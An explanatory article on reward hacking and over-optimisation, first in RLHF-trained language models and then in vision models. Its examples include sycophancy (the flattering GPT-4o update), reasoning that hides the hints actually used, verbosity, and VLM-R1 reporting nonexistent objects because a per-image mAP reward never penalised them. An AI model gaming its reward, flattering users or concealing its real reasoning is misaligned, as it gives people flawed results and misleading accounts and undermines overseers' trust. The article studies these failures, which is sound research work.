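# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when vision models are trained with RLHF and related methods

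## What RLHF optimises, and how a language model can optimise it too far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers have since applied similar training to vision models, which find, outline or describe what is in an image.

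RLHF and related methods train a model to raise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designers want (the true objective). Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the task any better. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward further after the true objective has stopped improving or begun to fall. Language models do both, and whether vision models do too depends a good deal on where their scores come from.

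### From examples to a reward model

Most later work follows a recipe from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers turned GPT-3, which continues text in the style of the internet, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

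Next the contractors compared outputs. They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 result from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the human choices:

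P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives P, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, from the reward model's score r for each answer. It gives each answer a strength of e^r, and P is A's share of the combined strength. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the choices people made.

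The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. No particular score therefore means "good enough", and the fitting doesn't determine where later training should stop. Reward models also predict people's choices imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that error is ordinary disagreement between people, but a policy can exploit the rest.

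### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The last step needs no new human labels. The model in training, now called the policy and written π, answers fresh prompts; the reward model scores the answers; and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

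The second term, the KL penalty, compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the SFT model. If the policy is 20 times more likely to give the answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

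Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But under plain reinforcement learning, performance fell on several public language benchmarks that the reward did not cover, and the researchers had to mix ordinary text prediction back into the training to recover most of the loss.

Several algorithms can do the reinforcing. In REINFORCE, the simplest, the policy samples an output, and the algorithm raises or lowers that output's probability in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used, limits the size of each step and trains an extra network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath project, drops the extra network and compares several answers to the same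 prompt instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the rule for an answer that earns reward R:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) reports that the developers of a variant, Dr. GRPO, identified a bias in the algorithm's original objective that can favour longer responses.

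### The over-optimisation curves

In *Over Optimization*, Lambert explains that an over-optimised model improves on the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure.

Tracking the true objective would require fresh human judgements throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

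They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is: the policy produces n answers, and the proxy's favourite is the output. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, Gao and colleagues measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gain in gold score, R, fitted two curves:

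best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly that gain erodes. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is as follows.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
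| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2. At d = 4, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is, on average, no better than one drawn at random from the starting policy. The proxy score keeps rising, so anyone watching it alone would see steady progress. The last row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully predicted the result at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. This makes the curve more credible than one fitted after the fact, but they did not test it anywhere near n = 24 million.

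Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. With the same invented values of a and b, its curve would peak where log d = 3, at a KL divergence of about 400. The real coefficients differ between the methods, so this number only illustrates how differently the formulas behave. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence cannot be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

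Over-optimisation set in more slowly with larger proxy models, but proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the bigger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did no more than early stopping would have done, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. Lambert holds that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues' measurement is the better evidence, though it comes from one set-up and they warn that it may be sensitive to training settings.

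Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking the output with the highest proxy score then selects for both real quality and lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, so the true reward keeps rising as the proxy does. Such noise alone therefore cannot explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are far longer than any it was trained on.

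Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem in that study and may have made it worse.

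Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the attainable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. K should therefore grow with log M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, closely matched the predicted dependence on M, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected among or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human preferences.

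All of these experiments use a model in place of the human judge. They measure the gap between the score being optimised and the gold score, but not any gap between the gold score and what people want.

### Four failures in language models

*Scaling Laws* shows the damage as a falling number, but in actual outputs it takes recognisable forms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tries to bring these forms under one explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human aims have many dimensions (truth, tone, safety, brevity), and a reward compresses them into a single number or a pass mark. Different behaviours therefore earn the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both pass a check of the final answer. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever of the equally scored behaviours is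 easiest to produce. The hypothesis also includes co-adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator adjust to each other over repeated rounds of training and may settle on shared blind spots.

The compression hypothesis is loose, because almost any failure can be described as compression after the fact, and the survey gives no number that could refute it. It is more useful as a prompt to ask which good and bad outputs a given reward scores alike, whether those outputs are bounding boxes or essays.

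Wang and colleagues describe four failures in text-only models, of which verbosity is the most familiar. For example, when a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, the model gives the figure, restates it, adds some history and ends with a summary. Raters tend to mistake length for thoroughness, so the reward model learns to favour longer answers, and the policy exploits this. Singhal and colleagues, whom the survey cites, traced a large part of the measured benefit of standard RLHF pipelines to length. The bias persists in newer reward models. Zheng and colleagues found that models which score each step of a chain of reasoning gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. Some reasoning models now produce repetitive reasoning and pointless self-corrections.

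Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the best-known case, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. Lambert recounts that it warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Wang and colleagues' survey cites Beacon, a test by Pandey and colleagues that makes models choose between accuracy and flattery. Among the twelve models tested, the larger ones were more sycophantic. The survey attributes this to more capable models being better at inferring what their users already believe. If that is right, making models larger will not by itself remove sycophancy.

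A model may also give reasons that had no part in producing its answer. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is C, and the model picks C because of the hint but writes a derivation that never mentions it. A reward for correct answers or plausible-looking steps does not distinguish this fabricated reasoning from reasoning the model actually used. Tutek and colleagues test for fabricated reasoning by erasing the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not rely on that step. Wang and colleagues report recent work in which reinforcement learning made reasoning models use hints more often, without a matching increase in how often the models disclosed using them.

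The fourth item on their list is over-optimisation, which is visible in training records but not in any single answer. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. Better reward models have not solved this problem. The survey reports that reward models that reason before scoring did better than plain ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

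These cases show that all four failures persisted into 2025 and 2026. They don't measure how often each failure occurs, so they can't show whether any of them is becoming more or less common.

### Boxes, masks and their scores

A short program can score the output of a vision model that locates things. In object detection, the model draws a rectangular box round each object, names its class and usually attaches a confidence. In segmentation, it produces a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. In visual grounding, it locates whatever a piece of text describes, such as "the man in the red hat". The score measures how closely the output agrees with the correct answer, which a human annotator has already drawn.

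The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the annotator's box round a car measures 10 by 10 units and the model draws a box of the same size two units too far to the right, the boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 0.67. That is a hit under the common threshold of 0.5 but a miss under 0.75. For masks, the formula counts pixels instead of area. IoU penalises boxes that are too large as well as too small. A box round the entire picture contains the car, but if the car fills a tenth of the picture, the IoU is only 0.1.

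For a whole image, precision is the share of reported boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a detector reports five boxes for a picture of four cars, and the boxes ranked first, second and fourth by confidence are hits. Precision is then 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Average precision combines the two by adding up the precision at each hit (1, 1 and 0.75), counting zero for the car that the detector never found, and dividing by the number of cars, which gives 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all object classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too.

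The last wrong box did not lower the detector's average precision. Adding a hundred more wrong boxes, all with lower confidence, would leave the score at 0.69 while precision fell to about 3%, and if one of them happened to be correct, the score would rise. Anyone who had to act on the output would find the detector with the extra boxes useless. Average precision is a sound way to compare detectors not trained to maximise it, but it is riskier as a reward for reinforcement learning.

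### Where the reward comes from

A fixed rule computes ground-truth metrics such as IoU and mAP from an annotated answer. Such scores are called verifiable rewards, as is a check on the answer to a mathematics problem. RLHF proper uses a learned preference model, a network fitted to people's choices between outputs. LLaVA-RLHF, an image-and-text assistant, used one that missed hallucinations. An automated judge is another model, often a large language model or vision-language model, that grades each output or checks it against the image. It costs much less than human labelling, but the policy learns to satisfy the judge's approximation of human standards, which misses some faults.

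Most reinforcement learning on perception models uses ground-truth metrics or automated judges, so it is RLHF only in a loose sense. Nobody compares pairs of outputs or fits a Bradley-Terry model. Most of the perception examples that Wang and colleagues discuss are of this kind, using rules on box overlap, penalties for redundant detections, or checks by a separate detector or segmenter. The training shares its final step with RLHF, in which a policy samples outputs and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces those that score well.

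Gao and colleagues attribute the falling half of their curve to outputs that lie outside the reward model's training data. A ground-truth metric such as IoU has no training data and is computed correctly for any box, so a smooth rise and fall like the one in the table above is less likely with such a metric than with a learned reward model or a judge. Reward hacking can still occur if the metric leaves out something that matters to the user, like the hundred spare boxes in the picture of four cars. This happened with VLM-R1, a vision-language model that learned under such a reward to report every object it was asked about.

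## Google's 2023 tests: detectors and segmenters tuned on their own metrics

Reinforcement learning on ground-truth metrics is older than VLM-R1, though researchers first used it mostly for narrow jobs, such as choosing among the candidate boxes of an existing detector. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Computer Vision Models With Task Rewards*, ran what appears to be the first broad test on tasks whose output is not text. The team, at Google DeepMind in Zürich, started from general-purpose models that had learned by imitation to detect objects, segment scenes and add colour to grey photographs. It then trained each model to raise a score. (A fourth model wrote captions, some of which broke off mid-sentence as their score rose.)

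Google used almost the same algorithm for each task but changed the reward. The rewards for detection and segmentation compared the output with human annotations, while the reward for colour used no annotations.

### Imitation, then REINFORCE

Each model takes an image x and outputs a sequence y of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. The first stage of training raises log P(y | x), the log probability of the annotated output y given the image, as SFT does for language models. The model learns what annotated outputs look like, but this objective doesn't account for which errors matter to a user.

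The second stage uses REINFORCE. One training step works as follows:

1. The policy samples an output y for the image.
2. It independently samples a second output, y′, for the same image.
3. The reward function scores both, and the algorithm takes the difference, r = R(x, y) − R(x, y′).
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that increases r log P(y | x).

Suppose the image shows five cars and the reward is the number found. The second output, y′, serves only as a baseline and finds three. If y finds four, r is +1 and y becomes more likely. If y finds two, r is −1 and y becomes less likely.

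The method needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative, so it works even with a count of cars, which jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful slope. The average reward is the sum of P(y) R(y) over all possible outputs. Its gradient is the sum of R(y) ∇P(y), which equals the average of R(y) ∇log P(y) over sampled outputs because ∇P = P ∇log P. Subtracting an independent baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, because the probabilities always sum to 1. GRPO's group average serves the same purpose. In 10,000-step segmentation runs by Pinto and colleagues, the quality score rose from 43.1 to 44.6 without a baseline, to 46.0 with a baseline from one extra sample, and to 46.2 with seven.

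Pinto and colleagues used no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. They saw no need for one, which they attribute partly to the imitation stage, but they caution that more complex set-ups may require it. Only the small learning rate and the fixed number of steps limited how far the policy could drift.

### Why the metrics needed substitutes

REINFORCE needs a reward for each image, but mAP is computed over a whole dataset. As *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) explains, average precision ranks all the detections of a class by confidence and matches each true object to at most one of them. Suppose a dataset has two photographs and the class is "cat". The first photograph contains one cat, which the detector finds with confidence 0.6. The second contains no cat, but the detector reports one. If the false report has confidence 0.3, the true box ranks first and average precision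 is 1. If the false report has confidence 0.9, average precision drops to 0.5. The first photograph and its detection are the same in both cases, so a score computed from that photograph alone cannot capture what its box contributes to mAP.

Panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class and separates individual objects such as one sheep from the next, has a similar difficulty. The usual metric is panoptic quality (PQ), which is computed for each class and then averaged over classes:

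PQ = (sum of IoUs of matched segments) / (matched + ½ unmatched predictions + ½ missed objects)

Suppose a model finds the only sheep in one photograph at an IoU of 0.9. In another photograph, it finds one of nine sheep at 0.9 and misses the other eight. Scored separately, the photographs get 0.90 and 0.18, an average of 0.54. Scored together, they get 1.8 / (2 + 4) = 0.30. When images are scored together, the value of one more correct segment depends on the counts in all the other images.

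Pinto and colleagues therefore wrote simpler rewards that a program can compute image by image:

detection: matched objects − 0.3 × duplicate boxes

segmentation: sum of IoUs of matched segments − 0.3 × unmatched predicted segments

A duplicate is a box that matches an object that another box has already matched. The detection reward is a proxy for recall. To raise mAP, the researchers averaged this reward over several IoU thresholds and weighted the classes by their frequency in the training data. They also added a supervised loss that trained the model to predict each box's IoU as its confidence. They reasoned that mAP follows recall closely as long as the detector ranks its boxes well.

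### What the 0.3 penalties do

Without the duplicate penalty, a policy could collect reward by drawing many boxes round the same object. Suppose a photograph contains one dog, and each box round it has a 50% chance of passing the IoU threshold, independently of the others. The expected rewards are:

| Boxes round the dog | Expected reward without penalty | Expected reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
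| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Without the penalty, every extra box helps a little, so the best policy fills its whole output with slightly shifted copies. Pinto and colleagues' detector uses six tokens per box (four coordinates, a class and a confidence) and can write 600 tokens, enough for 100 boxes. With the penalty, the best choice in this invented example is three boxes, so duplicates are limited but not eliminated.

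The detection reward also does not penalise boxes that match nothing, so a guess at what looks like an empty patch of grass can raise the reward but never lower it. The segmentation reward subtracts a penalty for every unmatched segment. If a doubtful segment would have an IoU of 0.8 when correct, reporting it raises the expected reward only when the chance of a match exceeds about 27%.

Both models changed as these incentives would predict. Pinto and colleagues visually inspected the outputs and found that the detector tuned for mAP reported many more boxes than before, and that the tuned segmenter produced fewer incoherent segments, especially for small objects.

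### The gains, and one large loss

The researchers trained the detector on COCO, a standard collection of annotated everyday photographs, after first training it for longer on a larger dataset. For segmentation they used UViM, which Kolesnikov, Pinto and colleagues had built for several vision tasks (*UViM*, 2022). Its language model writes a short code, here 256 tokens long, and a second network decodes the code into an output the size of the picture. The language model therefore had to learn which of its 256 choices were good from a single reward for the whole image.

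| Reward | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Average recall | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Recall | mAP | 39.2 | 16.8 |
| mAP substitute | Average recall | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| mAP substitute | mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| PQ substitute | Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |

These are large gains for a generic method. Pix2seq, an earlier detector that also outputs boxes as tokens, reached 47.1 mAP at the same model size with several hand-made adjustments, and 50.0 with a larger model. The tuned segmenter used images 512 pixels wide and slightly beat an untuned UViM that used 1,280-pixel images and scored 45.8.

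The second row of the table shows a failure or a side effect, depending on the true objective. Training for recall alone cut mAP by more than half, which Pinto and colleagues had expected because the recall reward encourages many low-quality boxes. The run succeeded for someone searching an archive who wants every possible match and can discard the rest, but it was over-optimisation for someone who needs a reliable ranking, even though the reward came from correct human annotations throughout. The mAP run kept nearly all of the recall gain without the loss in mAP, so high recall did not require bad rankings. But the two runs differed in several ways, so the figures don't separate the effect of the learned confidences from that of the stricter IoU thresholds.

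### Did the reward and the metric part ways?

A per-image substitute might diverge from the metric it replaces. Pinto and colleagues plotted both on validation images throughout training, for 100,000 steps of detection and 30,000 of segmentation, and saw no significant divergence. mAP rose slowly, from 52.3 after 20,000 steps to 52.7 after 40,000 and 53.2 after 60,000. The runs showed no downturn like the one Gao and colleagues had measured in language models.

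The comparison with Gao and colleagues is uneven, though, because their proxy was a learned model, while in the detection test both reward and metric come from a fixed comparison with the same annotated boxes. Agreement between the two shows that the reward was a good substitute for the metric, but it doesn't test whether the model served people better, because the metric itself stood in for the intended use. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in a real application the metric and the intended use might differ considerably.

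In *Beyond mAP*, Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022) studied what they call hedged predictions, the low-confidence near-copies that a model adds in case one of them turns out to be right. Like the spare boxes in the picture of four cars, they do not lower average precision. DETR, a well-known detector, gained 2 points of mAP when its developers replaced each "background" verdict with the next most likely class, which makes the model report 100 objects in every picture. Jena and colleagues then built a version of the segmenter SOLOv2 that filters out hedged predictions. Its average precision was 34.7, against 37.6 for the original, but its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 43.3, against 20.8 for the original. Average precision therefore favours the model with far more false alarms. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning; their designers found the weakness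 by hand while improving the benchmark score. Training a policy on a close substitute for mAP directly rewards exploiting the same weakness, and the extra boxes in Pinto and colleagues' detector may be partly of this kind.

People would not always choose even the annotated box. Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, showed 123 participants the boxes of three detectors at several sizes. Increasing the area by half cut one detector's average precision from 36.7 to 5.5, and doubling the area cut it to zero, yet participants picked the enlarged boxes more often than the originals. Four earlier user studies, reported in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022), found that people prefer the larger of two boxes with equal IoU, though an IoU reward scores both the same.

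The best size for the larger box is less certain. In a follow-up, Strafforello and colleagues retrained a detector to err on the large side, which gave boxes about 1.2 times the annotated size. Participants chose these in 37% of 660 judgements and the original boxes in 27%. They chose boxes enlarged by a fixed factor of 1.5, which had done well in the first study, in only 14%, and almost nobody chose them for large objects. The evidence supports a modest margin, mainly around small objects, when a person will look at the box. Strafforello and colleagues accept that a tight box is a reasonable target when the output goes to another program.

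### The colour test

Colourisation used the same two stages and another UViM model, trained by imitation on colour photographs. Imitation tends to produce faded colours. Pinto and colleagues wanted vivid ones but had some trouble writing a reward for them.

When they rewarded saturation directly, the policy soon learned to produce extremely saturated pictures. They therefore used a threshold, beyond which more saturation earns nothing. The policy could then do well by using one dominant colour for the whole image, so they added a term for variety. The final reward is a product:

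reward = (share of vivid pixels) × (entropy of hue)

Both terms use the Lab colour space, which describes a pixel with one number for lightness and two, a and b, for colour. A pixel counts as vivid if a² + b² > 10. This is a low threshold, equivalent to a distance from grey of just over 3, while pure red is at about 100. The other term is the entropy of the hues after sorting them into seven bins, which is highest when all seven are equally common.

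In 1,000 steps, the share of vivid pixels rose from 0.46 to 0.97 and the hue entropy from 1.03 to 1.84. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the typical picture went from the equivalent of 2.8 equally common hues to 6.3, out of a possible seven. Few real scenes contain such an even mixture, and an accurate colouring of a foggy street or a snowfield would score close to zero.

The reward is computed without reference to the true colours. A photograph of green grass, a blue sky and a red coat would get the same reward if it were recoloured, absurdly, with red grass, a green sky and a blue coat. The share of vivid pixels would be the same, and so would the entropy, which depends on how common each hue is but not on where it appears.

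Pinto and colleagues describe the tuned model's pictures as more visually appealing and show randomly chosen examples from before and after training. They report no human evaluation. Both numbers rose, so the policy learned its reward, but they don't measure whether people liked the results.

Studies of human judgement suggest that this kind of reward is easy to over-optimise. In *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022), ratings rose when the researchers made the colours of real photographs slightly stronger, then fell when they strengthened them further. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with language models. Observers also heavily penalised medium and large hue changes in natural objects, but tolerated them in manufactured ones. The cap on saturation deals with the first problem, but nothing in the reward prevents unnatural hues such as purple grass,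 and the entropy term may encourage them.

More recent work on colourisation separates vividness from accuracy. *OmniVR* (2026), on restoring archive film, reports a standard colourfulness score but notes that a higher score means more vivid, not more accurate. It also reports human comparisons of naturalness. For *MCIQA-2K* (2026), 16 people rated colourised pictures for smearing, implausible object colours and overall naturalness, with agreement scores of 0.76 to 0.82. This agreement suggests that human ratings would have been a workable check on the 2023 policy.

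### The argument from physical ground truth

The detector improved steadily under a reward based on annotations, while the colour policy exploited two versions of a reward that did not use them. This contrast seems to support an argument about perception in general that Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make in *Perception-R1*. They argue that robust rewards are simpler to develop for perception tasks because these have definite physical answers, such as points, lines and boxes, whereas feedback on language is often implicit and subjective.

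One could easily extend Yu and colleagues' argument to claim that reinforcement learning is safer for perception than for language, though they don't say so themselves. A detector can't earn reward by flattering a judge, because its boxes are scored against annotations that are fixed before training starts and that the policy can't influence. IoU is also a formula, not a learned model, so it has no training data for an unusual box to fall outside.

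*Perception-R1* also offers evidence that such rewards work. Yu and colleagues trained small vision-language models of 2 and 3 billion parameters with GRPO, using eight sampled answers per prompt and, unlike Pinto and colleagues, a KL penalty (β = 0.04). An answer in the required format earned +1, and any other answer earned −1. They added a task score based on IoU for visual grounding, distance between points for counting, and edit distance (the number of changes needed to correct a text) for reading a page. When a picture contained several objects, an algorithm first paired predictions with annotations to maximise the total score.

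Counting accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.1% on one validation set. On RefCOCO+, a grounding benchmark, the share of boxes passing an IoU of 0.5 rose from 77.1% to 81.7%. Average precision on COCO nearly doubled, from 16.1 to 31.9. Yu and colleagues say this matches specialised detectors, which somewhat overstates the result. It beats YOLOv3, from 2018, at 27.9, but not Faster R-CNN at 35.6 or DETR at 42.0. They also tested the model trained for counting on eight general benchmarks, and most scores were higher than the original model's or within about a point of them. The scores of Ouyang and colleagues' language model had fallen on comparable checks.

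Training a detector required rewarding more than box overlap, however. In Yu and colleagues' general formula, the task score is an average over the boxes the policy reports. For a picture of ten objects, a policy that reports only the easiest one at an IoU of 0.95 gets 0.95, while a policy that finds all ten at an average of 0.7 gets 0.7. Overlap alone therefore rewards reporting few boxes, the opposite of the incentive in Pinto and colleagues' recall reward. For detection, Yu and colleagues added terms for the class, the number of objects (an F1 score) and missed objects. In a trial on 10,000 images, each addition raised average precision.

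| Terms in the reward | Average precision on COCO |
|---|---|
| Format and IoU | 18.8 |
| + class | 20.2 |
| + number of objects (F1) | 27.6 |
| + penalty for missed objects | 28.1 |

The largest gain came from the term that discourages under-reporting. Every row used the same annotations, and only the formula that turned them into a score changed. A policy exploits loopholes in that formula. Yu and colleagues judged each version by average precision, with the limits already described, and did not look for reward hacking.

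Scoring against ground truth therefore removes errors in the judge, but the reward can still omit qualities that matter. It also helps only if the reward uses the ground truth available. The reward in the colour test did not, although the photographs had true colours. Rewarding matches to those colours would have penalised plausible but wrong guesses, since a grey picture rarely reveals whether a coat was red or blue.

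In their February 2023 preprint, Pinto and colleagues warned that a reward does not guarantee better results in actual use, and that a model may exploit weaknesses in the reward's definition. The conference version adds the colour and caption failures as examples. The remedies they list for future work include human feedback, separate models that detect unwanted outputs, and terms that keep the policy near its starting point. They also propose rewards based on the final use. For instance, a vision model that guides a robot's hand could earn its reward when the robot grasps the object.

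## VLM-R1: a detector that learned to report every object it was asked about

Pinto and colleagues wrote substitute rewards for detection because mAP is computed over a whole dataset, not a single image. Two years later, *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used mAP itself as the reward, computing it separately for each image. The policy learned to report objects that were not in the picture, and it was a worse detector after training than before.

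### One box or many

The researchers, from Om AI Research and Zhejiang University, wanted to know whether training with rule-based rewards, which had taught the language model DeepSeek-R1 to reason, would also work on images. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with just under 4 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and giving a separate reward for following the required format.

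VLM-R1 tests two tasks. In visual grounding, the prompt describes one object, the policy answers with one box, and the reward is the IoU. Training went smoothly, and over 600 steps accuracy on RefCOCO+ rose from 82.0% to 84.3%. On LISA-Grounding, a harder test whose descriptions require some outside knowledge, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, while SFT on the same data lowered it to 54.8%.

The other task was open-vocabulary detection, in which the prompt lists several things in ordinary words and the policy must box and label every instance of each. The training pictures came from D³, a dataset whose annotations also cover descriptions that do not apply to a picture. Shen and colleagues added one to three descriptions from other pictures to each prompt, so the policy was regularly asked for things that were not in the picture, which it should leave out of its answer. They set the weight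 of the KL penalty to 0.04 for grounding and to zero for detection.

Grounding allows only one box, so a policy can't gain by adding more. Detection leaves the number of boxes to the policy.

### Why false boxes cost nothing

The official COCO scoring code initially sets every entry in its precision table to −1. A comment in the code, quoted in the PyTorch forum thread *Precision and Recall missunderstanding*, says this is the value for absent categories. A class with no true objects keeps that value, and the code excludes that class when it averages over classes to get mAP.

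This is harmless when the code scores thousands of pictures together, because each of COCO's 80 classes appears in at least one of them, so false boxes for any class lower the score. But when the code scores a single picture, it ignores every class missing from that picture, along with any false boxes the policy drew for those classes.

Suppose a picture shows two dogs and the prompt asks for "dog, cat, car". A policy that draws two accurate dog boxes has an average precision of 1 for dogs. Cats and cars do not count, so its mAP is 1. A policy that draws the same two boxes and adds three imaginary cats and three imaginary cars also has an mAP of 1.

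The policy should therefore always guess when it is unsure. Suppose it has found both dogs and assigns a 5% probability to a blurred shape in the corner being a cat. If there is no cat, a box round the shape doesn't change the score. If there is one, the average covers two classes, and a well-placed box raises the score from 0.5 to 1. The guess adds 0.025 points on average and can never lower the score. At a probability of 1% or 0.1%, the average gain is smaller but still positive.

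GRPO passes this incentive on to the policy. When one guess in a group of eight answers is right, the answer containing it scores above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces that answer, including the guessing. If all the guesses in a group are wrong, they do not affect the rewards, so no prompt discourages guessing.

Extra boxes for objects that are present also barely reduce the reward. The policy gives no confidences, so Shen and colleagues assigned every box a confidence of 1, and the scoring code ranks tied boxes in the order it receives them. Copies of a dog box near the end of the list therefore leave the average precision for dogs unchanged, like the hundred spare boxes in the picture of four cars. Om AI Lab also notes in its post on the experiments that mAP barely penalises surplus false boxes. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the policy repeated both correct and incorrect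 boxes many times and still earned a fairly high reward.

### Worse than before training

Shen and colleagues tested the trained policies on two benchmarks that do count false boxes. One is a subset of COCO without the most crowded classes, scored over the whole dataset at once. Its prompts always asked for all 80 classes, most of which are absent from any one picture, so it is a hard test for a policy that reports whatever it is asked about. The other, OVDEval, includes requests deliberately chosen to be easy to confuse with something in the picture, and its version of average precision removes near-duplicate boxes before scoring. In the table, precision and recall are for the COCO subset at an IoU of 0.5.

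| Training | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
| Reward: AP at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| Reward: repaired mAP | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.50 |

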